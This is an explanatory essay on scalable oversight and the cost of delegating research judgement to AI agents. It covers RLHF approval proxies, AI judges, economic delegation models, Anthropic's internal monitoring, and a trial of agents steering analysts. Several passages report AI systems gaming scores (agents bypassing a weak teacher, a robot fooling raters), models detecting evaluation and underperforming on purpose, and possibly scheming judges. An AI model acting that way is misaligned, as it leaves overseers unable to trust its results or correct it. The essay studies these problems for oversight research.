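# Scalable oversight and the cost of delegating judgement to AI systems

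## What is scalable oversight, and what does it mean to delegate judgement?

Scalable oversight is a branch of AI safety research that looks for ways to let people supervise AI work they could not reliably assess unaided, usually with the help of other AI systems. This work used to be short, such as an answer to a question or a summary of an article. AI agents (language models that can run code, use tools and work for hours towards a goal) now also write software, run experiments and write up the results, and the companies that develop them use them to build the next generation of models. People would also like to delegate alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Agents can produce this research much faster than anyone can read it, so people also have to decide whether to delegate judging which of it is good.

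Delegating judgement means letting an AI system decide what to work on, what counts as good or what a result means, rather than only having it carry out a specified task.

### One project, from idea to conclusion

Suppose a team suspects that its language model flatters users and calls weak plans strong. Someone proposes fixing this by adding to the training data a few thousand conversations in which the assistant politely disagrees. Testing the idea would take perhaps two weeks. This means writing the conversations, training one copy of the model with them and one without, asking both copies the same thousand questions, and counting the flattering answers. All of this is execution, because the team can write the instructions beforehand and a competent stranger could follow them.

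The rest is judgement, which is needed throughout the project. Someone has to decide whether flattery is worth two weeks when the same people could study something worse, and what counts as flattering. If the retrained copy flatters in 9% of its answers and the other in 14%, someone has to decide whether the remedy worked or the model only learned to object in the first sentence and agree in the second. They also have to judge whether the result would hold for a larger model and whether it is good enough to act on. Execution involves smaller judgements too. If an agent drops forty "malformed" answers before counting, that choice might determine the entire result.

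*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) similarly argues that delegation in general involves more than dividing up a task, because it also transfers authority and responsibility. A team can have an agent do all the work and still keep the authority. It can also let the agent choose the remedy, decide that the forty answers did not count and write the conclusion, which a person then signs. The paperwork might look the same in both cases, but in the second, the team's control over the result depends on how good the agent's judgement is.

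### How approval becomes a training signal

Human judgement also shapes the agents themselves. Developers train chat assistants with a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which runs in two stages. First, people see two answers to the same prompt, A and B, and pick the better one. From many thousands of these choices the developers train a second network, the reward model, which gives every answer a number r. They fit the numbers so that the probability of a person preferring A comes out as

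P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. In the second stage, the developers adjust the assistant so that its answers get a higher r, usually with a penalty for differing too much from the original model. The reward model replaces the raters in this stage and can score as many answers as training requires, which makes the method affordable.

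The number r in the formula tracks what raters approve of, not whether A is actually better. Approval and quality go together as long as raters can tell good work from bad. Random mistakes mostly cancel out over thousands of comparisons, but mistakes that lean one way do not. Suppose the raters cannot follow a statistical argument and tend to prefer whichever write-up sounds surer and has tidier charts. The reward model learns that preference along with the others in the data, and the second stage pushes the assistant towards that style. Getting the statistics right might also raise the score a little, but sounding sure is easier. Collecting more comparisons from the same raters only reinforces the bias.

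OpenAI's 2017 post *Learning from human preferences* describes an early case in which people used their approval to train a simulated robot to grasp an object. The robot instead learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp to the people watching. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues for depth, which gave the raters the evidence they needed to recognise a real grasp. There may be no such cue to add when someone has to judge a forty-page analysis by an agent that knows the field better than they do.

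### Crisp, fuzzy and hard-to-supervise tasks

How much approval can mislead depends on the task. A crisp task has clear success criteria on which experts agree. The clearest example is a mathematical proof in a formal language, where a program checks every step. Tasks this easy to verify allow what Tomašev and colleagues call "trustless" delegation, because the person delegating doesn't need to trust whoever does the task.

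A fuzzy task lacks such criteria, and competent experts may disagree about it. For example, two good researchers could disagree about which of three follow-ups to the flattery experiment deserves the next month of work, without either making a blunder. Such disagreement is a nuisance, but it is at least visible, and asking several people helps.

A hard-to-supervise task is a fuzzy task on which human judgement is systematically flawed, so human approval does not show that an answer is correct. One example is judging whether a new model that behaves well in tests will behave as well after release. Tomašev and colleagues cite experiments in which language models detected that they were being evaluated, and others in which models deliberately underperformed. A reviewer who takes such a model's good test behaviour at face value will err towards "safe" every time. A second reviewer with the same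 habit will make the same error, and their agreement will look like confirmation.

Alignment research contains all of these. But Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, says in *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) that alignment research often requires solving much "fuzzier" problems than research on making models more capable does. The publication describes an experiment in which Claude agents proposed and tested their own alignment ideas.

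People who cannot measure what they care about usually measure a proxy, something closely related to it. The share of answers that an evaluator marks as flattering is a proxy for flattery, and the reward model's r is a proxy for quality. Reward hacking means raising the score without doing what the designers wanted it to measure, and it requires no hostile intent. Economists have long studied the principal-agent problem, in which someone who takes on a task has motives of their own and may withhold information from the person who assigned it. Tomašev and colleagues write that most present AI agents arguably have no such hidden agenda, but an imperfect objective can produce a similar divergence.

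Anthropic describes an experiment in which agents tried to game the score, even though the researchers had chosen the problem because it had a single objective measure of success. The agents were looking for ways to train a strong model on labels from a weaker one, which served as its teacher. On maths problems, one agent found that the most common answer was usually correct, so it told the strong model to pick that answer and skipped the teacher. In a coding task, the strong model had to predict whether a piece of code was right, and the agent found that it could run the code against some tests and read off the answer. Either trick could raise the score without showing anything about learning from a weak teacher. The researchers detected and disqualified these entries.

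The last term is the AI judge, a model that scores, ranks or approves the work of a model. In the flattery project, the team would probably have a third model mark the two thousand answers, because nobody would want to read them all. The judge's verdict is one more proxy. If the judge counts any opening objection as disagreement, a copy that objects first and then agrees will get excellent marks.

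### How the meaning of the term shifted

The term is about ten years old. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) listed scalable oversight as one of five practical research problems, though they meant something more modest by it than researchers do today. Their example was an office-cleaning robot that should maximise something like how satisfied its owner would be after inspecting the result for a few hours. She cannot spend that long on every training example, so training has to rely mostly on signs that are quick to check, such as whether any dirt is visible, with only occasional careful inspections. A robot can do well on the quick checks by hiding the dirt. One approach they proposed was semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the agent sees its true reward on only a small fraction of occasions and has to learn as much as it can from those.

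This version assumes that the owner has little time to check the office but can tell whether it is clean when she does. From 2018 on, researchers dropped the assumption that the overseer can always judge the work. They proposed methods such as debate, in which two models argue opposite sides before a human judge, for questions that a person might not be able to settle alone even with unlimited time. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues defined the problem in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. Anthropic now uses the term for aligning models smarter than humans, and gives the example of a model that writes millions of lines of code too complicated for people to understand.

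Both shortages exist today, and they call for different remedies. Hiring more readers, or properly checking a random sample of projects, would help if a careful reader could find the flaw in the flattery project within a day. Neither would help much if she would still miss it after a month.

### How much research AI systems lead now

In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* described the company as "delegating a growing share of AI development" to AI systems. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a prototype index of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs. The index uses a scale devised by Epoch AI, a research institute, that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human in the loop). At AL3, the AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4,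 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. More than 90% of the work was at the collaborative level or above, and none was at AL5.

Anthropic compiled these figures about itself from internal records such as Slack messages and used its own models to do the rating, so an AI judge helped measure how much the AI does. The index also measures who does the work rather than who judges it. A person still supervises every AL4 task, and the 26% share doesn't measure how closely that person checks the work.

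The same month, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, said in a post titled *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had reached an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that works under human direction on well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people continue to set the research priorities. By that definition, people delegate the execution but keep most of the judgement. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives March 2028 as OpenAI's target date for an AI researcher that can advance work on deep learning and alignment.

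Anthropic's June essay, as summarised by gentic.news, gives one published figure that does concern judgement. When the task was to pick the better next step in a research session, the best model's choice beat the human's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. This is a small judgement, made within a project that someone else thought worth starting. Anthropic wrote that humans still had the advantage, for now, in larger judgements such as choosing which problems matter and recognising a dead end.

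On 5 November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) after eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It attributed most of the current acceleration to the use of AI. Staff said the acceleration came mainly from AI assistance and much less from fully autonomous work, which fits an index with a quarter of the work at AL4 and none at AL5.

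METR's estimate is better evidence than a company's own, but it has gaps. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the estimate rests on benchmarks of easily verified tasks and may overstate the real improvement. METR also gave very little weight to informal polls in which employees put their own speed-up at around twelve times. In a May review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised a staff survey for its sample size, coarse questions and framing. Anthropic also had the right to redact the November assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, conceded that this makes METR's work harder for others to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details would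 have shown other developers how to go faster.

A doubling of pace does not by itself show that people have delegated any judgement, since they could in principle still be making every important decision, only more often. It does leave them less time for each one. Anthropic has a formal threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", roughly a doubling of the fastest sustained earlier rate that is plausibly due to AI automating research. The company has told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks that it already has. (Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.)

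### What "scale" and "alignment" mean here

Scale, in the trade-off between scale and alignment, is the amount of research that gets done and assessed per hour of human attention. Anthropic's monitoring shows how small the human share of review can be. Mint reports that in August about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked every action before the agent could carry it out. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 cases a week reached a human, or one for every 2,000 flagged transcripts. These monitors look for dangerous conduct, not bad science, but any large research effort run by agents would probably need a similar arrangement, with AI judges assessing most of the work and people seeing a small fraction of it.

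In management theory, span of control is the number of workers one manager can effectively manage. Tomašev and colleagues apply the term to AI, where it means the number of agents an expert can reliably oversee without excessive fatigue and with an acceptably low error rate. They treat that number as an open question. Anthropic already faces this limit in software development. As Claude writes more of the code, human review has become the constraint, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

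Alignment is the degree to which the research, and the AI systems people build on it, match what people intend and would endorse if they could inspect everything. An agent can reduce alignment by gaming its score or by honestly reaching a wrong conclusion that nobody catches. In the flattery project, alignment would be lower if a model were released with a good score for candour but flattered users in a way the AI judge missed. A person reading the transcripts might or might not have noticed the flattery, but reading them would have left her no time for the next nineteen projects.

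## Why does delegating judgement gain scale and lose control?

The argument that delegation gains scale and loses control rests on four claims:

1. Agents produce more results than people can check.
2. An AI judge can check all of them, so it stops more errors than people who check a few.
3. The judge has faults of its own, and picking the work it scores highest tends to pick work it has overrated.
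4. People who haven't looked into a result have little basis for overruling the judge, so they mostly approve what it approves.

Each of these is plausible, but how much they matter depends on quantities such as how often the judge errs and whether its errors tend in one direction. Three small models show how, using illustrative numbers rather than measurements. Readers can redo the calculations with other numbers.

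### A day's results and one reviewer

Suppose a group of agents produces 100 results a day, of which 10% are wrong. A person has time to check five of the 100, picked at random, and catches 80% of the errors in those five. Her sample contains half an error on average, so she catches an average of 0.4 errors a day and misses the other 9.6.

Suppose an AI reviewer reads all 100 results and catches 70% of the errors, which the agents then fix. It is worse than she is at reviewing a single result, but it stops seven errors a day and lets three pass. To stop as many, she would have to check 7 / (0.1 × 0.8) = 87.5 results a day, more than seventeen times what she has time for. Even an AI reviewer that caught only 5% of the errors would stop 0.5 a day, more than the 0.4 she stops.

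Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, gives a general form of this calculation. If agents get a share p of their results right, a reviewer catches a share c of the errors she checks, and the target is a share q of correct results, she has to review at least

(q − p) / ((1 − p) × c)

of everything the agents produce. In Azevedo's example the agents are right 55% of the time, the reviewer catches 65% of errors and the target is 80%, so she has to review about 85% of the output. Below that, no clever way of distributing the work will reach the target. The rest of Azevedo's theory rests on stronger assumptions and has mostly been through simulations only, but this part is arithmetic.

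The group loses control because of which errors remain. The 9.6 errors that get past the human reviewer each day are of every kind, since each result was equally likely to be among the five she checked. The three that get past the AI reviewer are the ones it can't detect. If it can't recognise a particular statistical mistake, every result with that mistake passes. After 250 working days the group has 750 wrong results instead of 2,400, but many may be wrong in the same way, and later projects build on them. A second AI reviewer helps only to the extent that it catches errors the first one misses.

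The person can still spend her five checks on work the AI reviewer has passed. Three results in 100 are now wrong, so she would catch an error about once every eight days, provided these errors are as visible to her as the rest and she doesn't simply defer to the AI's verdict. Her checks remove few errors, but they can help her learn what kinds of errors the reviewer misses. If the reviewer was trained on human approval, though, it may miss the same errors she does. She would then find nothing wrong and be falsely reassured about the reviewer.

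Azevedo describes a further problem, "masking", in which corrected output hides how badly the agents are doing. In the example, 97% of the corrected results are right. If the agents made twice as many errors, the reviewer would stop 14 of the 20 errors, and 94% of the corrected results would still be right. A team that watched only the corrected output would see a drop of just three points. Azevedo advises using the agents' record before correction to decide how much autonomy they get.

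### How much attention each result gets

The calculation above assumes that a check catches a fixed 80% of errors, but a reviewer can spend ten minutes or a week on a result. In *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, writes that people who discuss scalable oversight mostly picture an AI whose actions are too subtle for humans to understand at all. He thinks the more central case is an AI that takes very many actions, any one of which a person would eventually understand, but only after more hours than anyone can spare.

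The discussion under his post gives the example of an agent that submits a change to a program. A reviewer could judge whether the change is good or introduces a vulnerability by reading the agent's full record of work, the tests it wrote and the relevant parts of the program, but she can't do that for every change.

On this view, each amount of human effort per action has a best achievable quality of oversight, and there is no threshold at which oversight stops working. Scalable oversight aims to get better quality for the same effort. In the first model, suppose the AI reviewer only flags results and leaves the decisions to the person, and suppose it mistakenly flags 10% of the good results. It then flags seven wrong results and nine good ones. If she spends her five checks on these 16 results, the five she checks will include about 2.2 errors on average. She will catch 1.75 errors a day,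 more than four times as many as before, in the same time.

Shlegeris also asks how many labels training will need, where a label is any output of the oversight process, such as a reward or a preference between two actions. If larger models learn more from each label, the best plan may be to use far fewer labels than today and spend far more on each. A developer that needed only a few hundred could have a statistician spend several days on each one, instead of relying on raters who can't follow a statistical argument. Whether large models learn that efficiently is an open question that Shlegeris wants researched. Delay is a separate constraint, because agents may sit idle while they wait for a review, and continuous training works worse when labels arrive late.

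This is a good argument about the near future. Shlegeris thinks much of the risk comes from early systems that aren't much smarter than people, and he finds it implausible that a dangerous action by one of them would get past a company that spent its entire budget checking it. But delegating judgement still trades control for scale. In the flagging example, the person makes every decision put to her, but the AI chooses what she looks at, so she never sees the three errors it didn't flag. On a task that is hard to supervise, more hours might only make her more confident. Shlegeris accepts that the distinction disappears for a sufficiently subtle action, because checking it would cost more than the whole project.

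### Picking the best of many

Judges also rank things. Agents might propose 100 research ideas, and an AI judge picks the one to pursue. Give each idea a true value V, and let the judge's score be

S = V + E

where E is the judge's error. Suppose V and E are independent and both follow the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. This judge has no overall bias, because its errors average zero.

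V and E are independent, so their variances add, giving S a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The largest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution is 2.51 on average, so the winning idea scores about 1.41 × 2.51 = 3.55. Because V and E have the same distribution and S is their sum, each accounts for half of the winning score on average. The winning idea is therefore worth about 1.77, and the judge overrates it by the same amount, even though it doesn't overrate ideas in general.

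| Ideas | Winner's score | Winner's true value | True value of the best idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.85 |

The winning idea improves slowly as the number of ideas grows, roughly with the square root of the logarithm of that number. Its score overstates its quality by an amount that grows at the same rate, from 1.09 with ten ideas to 2.72 with ten thousand.

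A noisy judge can still be worth having, because scale compensates for a lot of noise, up to a point. A person who judged perfectly but had time for only five ideas would pick one worth 1.16 on average, compared with 1.77 for the judge's pick from 100. If the judge's errors were twice as large, with a standard deviation of 2, only a fifth of the score would be true value. Its pick from 100 would then score 5.61 and be worth 1.12, slightly less than the person's.

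The overstatement would also be harmless if people knew how large the judge's errors tend to be, because they could halve every score and get the right expectation. But estimating the size of the errors requires comparing scores with true values, and people delegated the judging because true values were hard to get.

All of this assumes normally distributed errors, which are almost never extreme. Heavy-tailed errors, which are extreme much more often, change the result. The Cauchy distribution, for example, looks like a bell curve but has tails that thin out very slowly. If errors follow this distribution, the largest error among 100 ideas is typically around 46. No idea has a true value anywhere near that, so the idea with the largest error wins regardless of its true value. The winner's expected true value is about 0.06, and with 1,000 ideas it falls to about 0.006. An idea picked at random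 is worth 0 on average, so the judge's choice is little better than a random one, and adding more candidates makes it worse.

When an idea's true value V is standard normal, its expected value given a score s is −g′(s)/g(s), the rate at which the logarithm of the score density g falls at s. With normal errors this equals s/2, so the expected value always rises with the score. With Cauchy errors it is about 2/s for large s, so beyond a certain point the expected value falls as the score rises.

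*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) takes its title from Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. The paper proves that selecting for higher and higher scores can still raise the expected true value without limit. The proof assumes that the error in the scores is independent of the true value and has a tail that falls off faster than any exponential curve, and that the true value has a finite mean and no upper bound.

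It is hard to tell by random sampling whether a real judge's errors are that well behaved, because random samples rarely reach the extremes. *Catastrophic Goodhart* therefore also describes a deliberate search for text that a reward model scores very highly. Agents that train against a judge carry out a similar search without being asked to. In Anthropic's experiment, the agents that skipped the weak teacher had found this kind of scoring error. Errors that an agent finds by searching are also no longer independent of the work it submits, so the theorem does not apply to them.

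### Leaving a decision to someone better informed

In the first two models, the judge makes mistakes but has no preferences of its own. Economists have studied judges that do have preferences since the 1970s, when Bengt Holmström asked how much freedom a principal, who has the right to decide, should give an agent who knows more but has somewhat different preferences. *The Economics of Advice* (Ottaviani, 2000) works through the simplest version of this problem.

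Let x be the right decision, a number between 0 and 1 with every value equally likely. It could be the share of next year's budget that a research programme deserves. The principal doesn't know x. If she chooses a, she loses (a − x)². The agent knows x but would like x + b, where b is a bias that the principal knows about. If she decides without him, her best choice is 1/2, and her average loss is

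∫₀¹ (1/2 − x)² dx = 1/12 ≈ 0.083

If she delegates, the agent always chooses x + b and she loses b². Delegating is therefore better when b² < 1/12, or when b is below about 0.29. If the agent overfunds every programme by a tenth of the budget, she loses 0.01, about an eighth of what she would lose by deciding herself without knowing x.

She can do better still by forbidding any choice above 1 − b. Her average loss then falls to b² − (4/3)b³, which makes delegation better than deciding alone for any bias below 0.5. Holmström found more generally that an agent should get more discretion the closer his preferences are to the principal's, as summarised in the reading list *Algorithmic Delegated Choice* (2025). In *Benefiting from Bias*, Ball and Gao (2023) derive the same result for a wider class of preferences, showing that the cap should be lower the more biased an informed agent is.

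Having the agent advise and the principal decide works surprisingly badly in this model, even though most people would like to use an AI judge this way. An agent who wants a larger number has reason to exaggerate. The principal knows this and discounts his reports, so only vague messages remain credible. With a bias of 0.1, the most he can credibly convey is whether x is above or below 0.3. The principal's average loss is then about 0.031, three times her loss if she let him decide. Once the bias reaches 0.25, his advice carries no information, although delegating still beats guessing until the bias reaches 0.29.

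Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, shows more generally that a principal should delegate rather than ask for advice as long as the conflict of interest isn't too large relative to her uncertainty. He also finds that keeping a veto usually makes her worse off, unless the conflict is extreme. The worry that an AI system is pursuing a hidden objective is a worry about extreme conflict, so this finding is no reason to give up a veto over AI agents. The result about advice also assumes that the adviser distorts his reports to get his way. An AI judge might do that, but it might instead report what it finds and sometimes be wrong, in which case its advice would be more useful than Dessein's model implies.

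### The right to decide and the power to decide

A person can hold a veto without knowing enough to use it well. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A principal can always overrule a subordinate, but if she knows little about the matter and their objectives aren't too far apart, she does best to approve his proposal, because whatever she picked instead would probably be worse. They mention the overloaded superior who has too many activities under her to give each enough time, and who ends up endorsing many projects she wouldn't have chosen.

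Their basic equations can describe the reviewer from the first model. Let B be the principal's gain from her favourite project, P the probability that she is informed, and Q the probability that the agent is. Let α be the share of B that she can expect from the agent's favourite. Leaving aside the cost of finding things out, she gets

- P·B + (1 − P)·Q·α·B if she keeps formal authority
- Q·α·B + (1 − Q)·P·B if she gives it up

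Suppose she looks into five projects in 100, so P is 0.05, while Q is 0.9 and α is 0.8. She gets 0.734B with formal authority and 0.725B without it, a difference of less than one per cent of B. The agent's favourite goes ahead in 85.5% of cases when she has authority and 90% when she doesn't. If she could look into half the projects, she would get 0.86B with authority and 0.77B without. Her right to decide is therefore worth little unless she has time to investigate the projects.

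Aghion and Tirole argue that giving up control also has a benefit. An agent who expects his superior to interfere puts less effort into finding good projects, so leaving him alone encourages initiative. This probably matters much less for AI agents, which will usually work through a task whether or not a person might reject the result. The benefit of delegating to them is mainly the time saved.

They also describe an intermediate arrangement, "contingent delegation", in which the agent starts without approval and the principal evaluates the project later. If she discovers that it was a serious mistake, she stops it at some loss. This would suit much AI research, where a bad experiment wastes little more than computing time. But it works only if she discovers the mistake while she can still reverse it. Tomašev and colleagues therefore call for stricter limits on tasks with irreversible effects,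 such as deleting a database or sending an external email. A company that released a model because of a mistaken safety result could withdraw it, but could not undo what the model had already done.

### Where AI systems depart from the economic model

The threshold of 0.29 assumes that the principal knows the bias b. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, call this assumption unrealistic for AI systems, and dropping it makes a large difference. Ottaviani shows that when the bias is uncertain, the expected loss from delegating is the average of b², so rare but severe biases count heavily. Suppose an AI judge has a 90% chance of no bias and a 10% chance of a bias of 1, which puts every decision off by the full range. Its average bias is 0.1, well below the threshold, but its expected loss is also 0.1. That is more than the 0.083 from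 deciding in ignorance, and ten times the loss from a judge whose bias is known to be 0.1. In this example, delegation becomes a mistake once the chance of the severe bias exceeds about one in twelve.

*Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers a principal who knows even less. She has no idea which values of x are likely and wants to minimise her worst possible loss. If she has to settle on one fixed set of permitted choices, she should delegate fully when the bias b is at most 1/2 and not at all when it is larger. She can do better by randomising. When b is exactly 1/2, for example, she could fix the decision at 1/4 with probability 1/3 and otherwise let the agent choose anything between 1/2 and 1, which lowers her worst expected loss from 1/4 to 3/16.

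The best rule that He and colleagues find always permits a low default choice, always forbids the range just above it, and sometimes allows a band of higher choices, so the agent departs from the default only with a strong reason. If the principal knows only an upper limit on the agent's bias, the best rule is the one designed for that limit. But nobody has a reliable way to set a low limit for an AI judge that might be scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective).

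The bias also has to stay constant. Aghion and Tirole treat the fit between the two parties' objectives as given, though they note that an employer could improve it through recruitment and training. But training creates an AI system's objectives, and developers repeat it for every new version, so an estimate of b for one version may not hold for the next. Training that rewards whatever the principal approves of also removes only the biases she notices, so her estimate of b would shrink faster than b itself.

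If she learned the right answer after each decision, she could correct for much of this, because averaging a − x over many decisions would reveal the bias. Herrmann and colleagues sketch a version where a principal repeatedly chooses between deciding herself and delegating, and learns from the results. In preliminary simulations she converges on the better choice. They add that such trial and error becomes less useful as the stakes rise. It also needs observable results. When x stays hidden, the principal sees only x + b, and unless she already knows how often programmes deserve generous funding, she can't distinguish a run of good programmes from a generous agent. Alignment research often has this problem, since the true value of a safety finding may become clear only after release, if at all.

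### When delegation brings results closer to what people want

People make errors of judgement too. If an AI judge's errors are smaller, delegating to it can improve alignment as well as scale, so people should not necessarily keep every judgement for themselves.

Ottaviani's model has a variation that makes this precise. Suppose the agent sees the right answer with probability t and otherwise sees a random number, without knowing which. Delegation then costs (1 − t²)/12 + b². Give the principal a signal of the same kind, correct with probability s, and no bias. Deciding for herself costs her (1 − s²)/12, so delegation is better when

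b² < (t² − s²)/12

How much misalignment, or bias, a person should accept from an AI depends on how much more accurate the AI's judgement is than hers. If the AI's signal is right 90% of the time and hers 60%, she should accept any bias up to 0.19. With a bias of 0.1, her expected loss is about 0.026 if she delegates and 0.053 if she doesn't, so relying on her own judgement would give her decisions further from what she wants. If her signal were right 85% of the time, she should accept a bias of no more than about 0.085.

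Herrmann and colleagues make the same case with fewer restrictions. People already delegate to financial advisers whose fees they would rather not pay, because the advice is worth more than the fee. Besides accuracy and alignment, their framework includes reach, the range of problems an agent can take on. In one example, Alice and Bob have identical beliefs and values, and each may open boxes that contain gains or losses. Bob can open two boxes that Alice can't, and both contain only gains. Alice does better by delegating to him, even if he charges a moderate fee. Similarly, AI agents could run experiments that no human team has time to run. Reach can also make things worse if it gives an agent access to options that a person could never have taken and wouldn't have wanted.

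Better information isn't always enough to justify delegating. In another example, Bob gets a hint about what is in the box, but his preferences differ from Alice's by an amount she can't predict, and she does better by deciding for herself.

Their main theoretical result is that the alignment a principal needs depends on how widely she delegates. To be willing to leave any decision at all to an agent, she would have to agree with its preferences once she learned what it believed and valued, which amounts to near-perfect alignment. She can leave it one kind of decision if she expects better results on that kind. An AI judge that marks answers for flattery has a narrow job, and a team can compare a sample of its marks with careful human ones. Deciding which problems a research programme should work on, and which of its findings to believe, covers a far wider range of decisions, and a team can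 check much less of it this way.

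## Do experts keep their own judgement when they work with AI agents?

An agent that works beside an expert for an hour may change what she thinks, and her approval then partly reflects the agent's opinion. The economic models leave this out because they assume the principal weighs her own opinion against the agent's before deciding whose to act on. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes a randomised trial of this influence by Amaç Herdağdelen, Hailey Joren and Alex Tamkin. Fifty professional analysts worked with an agent whose preferences the researchers had set by coin flip. The analysts chose the agent's preferred option in 86% of the main analytical decisions.

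### An analysis with four open choices

The analysts all had experience in causal inference, the part of statistics used to work out causes from data. Each spent about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Opus 4.8. They had to estimate how much an advisory programme had helped farms in a fictional cooperative and recommend whether to expand or end the programme.

The analysts had to make four choices of method, each between two defensible options. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists several of them. Analysts could measure productivity as crop yield per hectare or as yield per unit of operating cost. They could compare the farms' results after adjusting for differences between farms, or use difference-in-differences, which compares how much each group changed over time. They also had to decide whether the estimate should cover all member farms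 or only those in the programme, and how to weight the data. Such choices can change the answer. For example, if the advisers persuaded farmers to buy a lot more fertiliser, yield per hectare might rise while yield per dollar fell.

For each decision, the researchers picked one option at random and prompted the agent to argue for it. They also told it to stay honest, not to alter the data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. The analysts did not know about these instructions.

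KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started. Registering a plan beforehand stops researchers from choosing whichever analysis gives the most striking result. The late registration is a flaw, but it probably matters little for an effect as large as the one in this study.

### How far the agent's preference moved the analysts

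If the agent had had no influence, the analysts would have agreed with its randomly assigned position about half the time. If each option was equally likely to be assigned, 86% agreement means that an analyst was 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent argued for it than when it argued for the alternative (2 × 0.86 − 1 = 0.72). Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями* reports the agreement rate for each decision, so the effect on each can be calculated with the same formula.

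| Decision | Agreement with the agent | Effect of the agent's preference |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | 92% | 84 points |
| Weighting of the data | 90% | 80 points |
| Method of comparison | 82% | 64 points |
| Farms covered | 81% | 62 points |

Each analysis combines these four choices. If the choices were independent, about 55% of the analysts would have matched the agent on all four, compared with 6% by chance. Coin flips would then have determined the whole method in around half of the analyses.

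Some analysts had stated a preference before the agent argued for an option. According to the Romanian news agency Mediafax, they changed their minds 60% of the time when the agent argued for the other option and 6% of the time when it agreed with them. If the agent was equally likely to agree or disagree with them, they ended up on its side in about 77% of cases. Across all analysts the figure was 86%, so those who had not yet stated a preference probably followed the agent even more often. This makes sense because experts often form their view of a method while working through the data, and in this trial they did that work with an agent that was arguing for one side.

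### What the analysts said about their choices

When the analysts explained their decisions afterwards, 77% used at least one argument the agent had made, sometimes in almost the same words, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

The rest were not necessarily hiding something, since someone who explains why she chose difference-in-differences will normally give the statistical reason, not the name of the colleague who suggested it. But a manager who read these explanations would have been unlikely to notice that the agent had shaped the analysis.

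The analysts' impressions of the agent's influence wouldn't have helped her much either. In the final survey, 52% considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. But Obozrevatel reports that the agent influenced them about as much as it did the analysts who acknowledged its leading role. Analysts who followed the agent closely were also about as confident in their conclusions as those who didn't.

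People had trouble recognising such influences long before AI agents existed. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents and students property listings with manipulated asking prices. The prices swayed the estate agents, who had an average of seven to nine years' experience, as much as the students. The students admitted this, but the estate agents mostly insisted that they had relied on the property and their own judgement.

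### The final recommendation moved less

The agent had much less influence on whether analysts recommended expanding the programme. When the agent favoured expansion to all farms, 54% of analysts recommended it, compared with 36% when the agent favoured something else. This 18-point difference is a quarter of the average effect on the four choices of method.

It is also uncertain, because with 50 people the margin of error on such a difference is roughly 27 points either way. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* gives p-values for the effect on the recommendation as a whole, which had more than two possible answers. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if the agent had no effect. It was 0.037 in the unadjusted analysis and 0.069 in the main one, which adjusted for participants' characteristics. Only the first is below the usual threshold of 0.05. Both values come from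 one-tailed tests, for an effect in one direction only. Two-tailed tests would roughly double them, putting both above the threshold.

The researchers attribute this to the analysts having an estimate by this stage, which they could compare with the task's threshold of a 3–4% improvement in productivity. This is plausible, and it suggests that agreeing on a decision rule beforehand gives some protection. But the estimate depended on four choices that the agent had heavily influenced, so an analyst could apply the threshold independently and still be influenced by the agent. The 18 points leave out any such influence, because they measure only the effect of the agent's advice about the recommendation.

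### When is following an argument a loss of judgement?

Both options in each choice were reasonable, and the agent argued honestly for one of them. TecnoAndroid points out that following a convincing and methodologically sound argument doesn't in itself mean giving up intellectual autonomy. An analyst has used her judgement if she listens to a good case for yield per hectare, finds nothing wrong with it and adopts it. If she was indifferent between the options beforehand, she has lost nothing.

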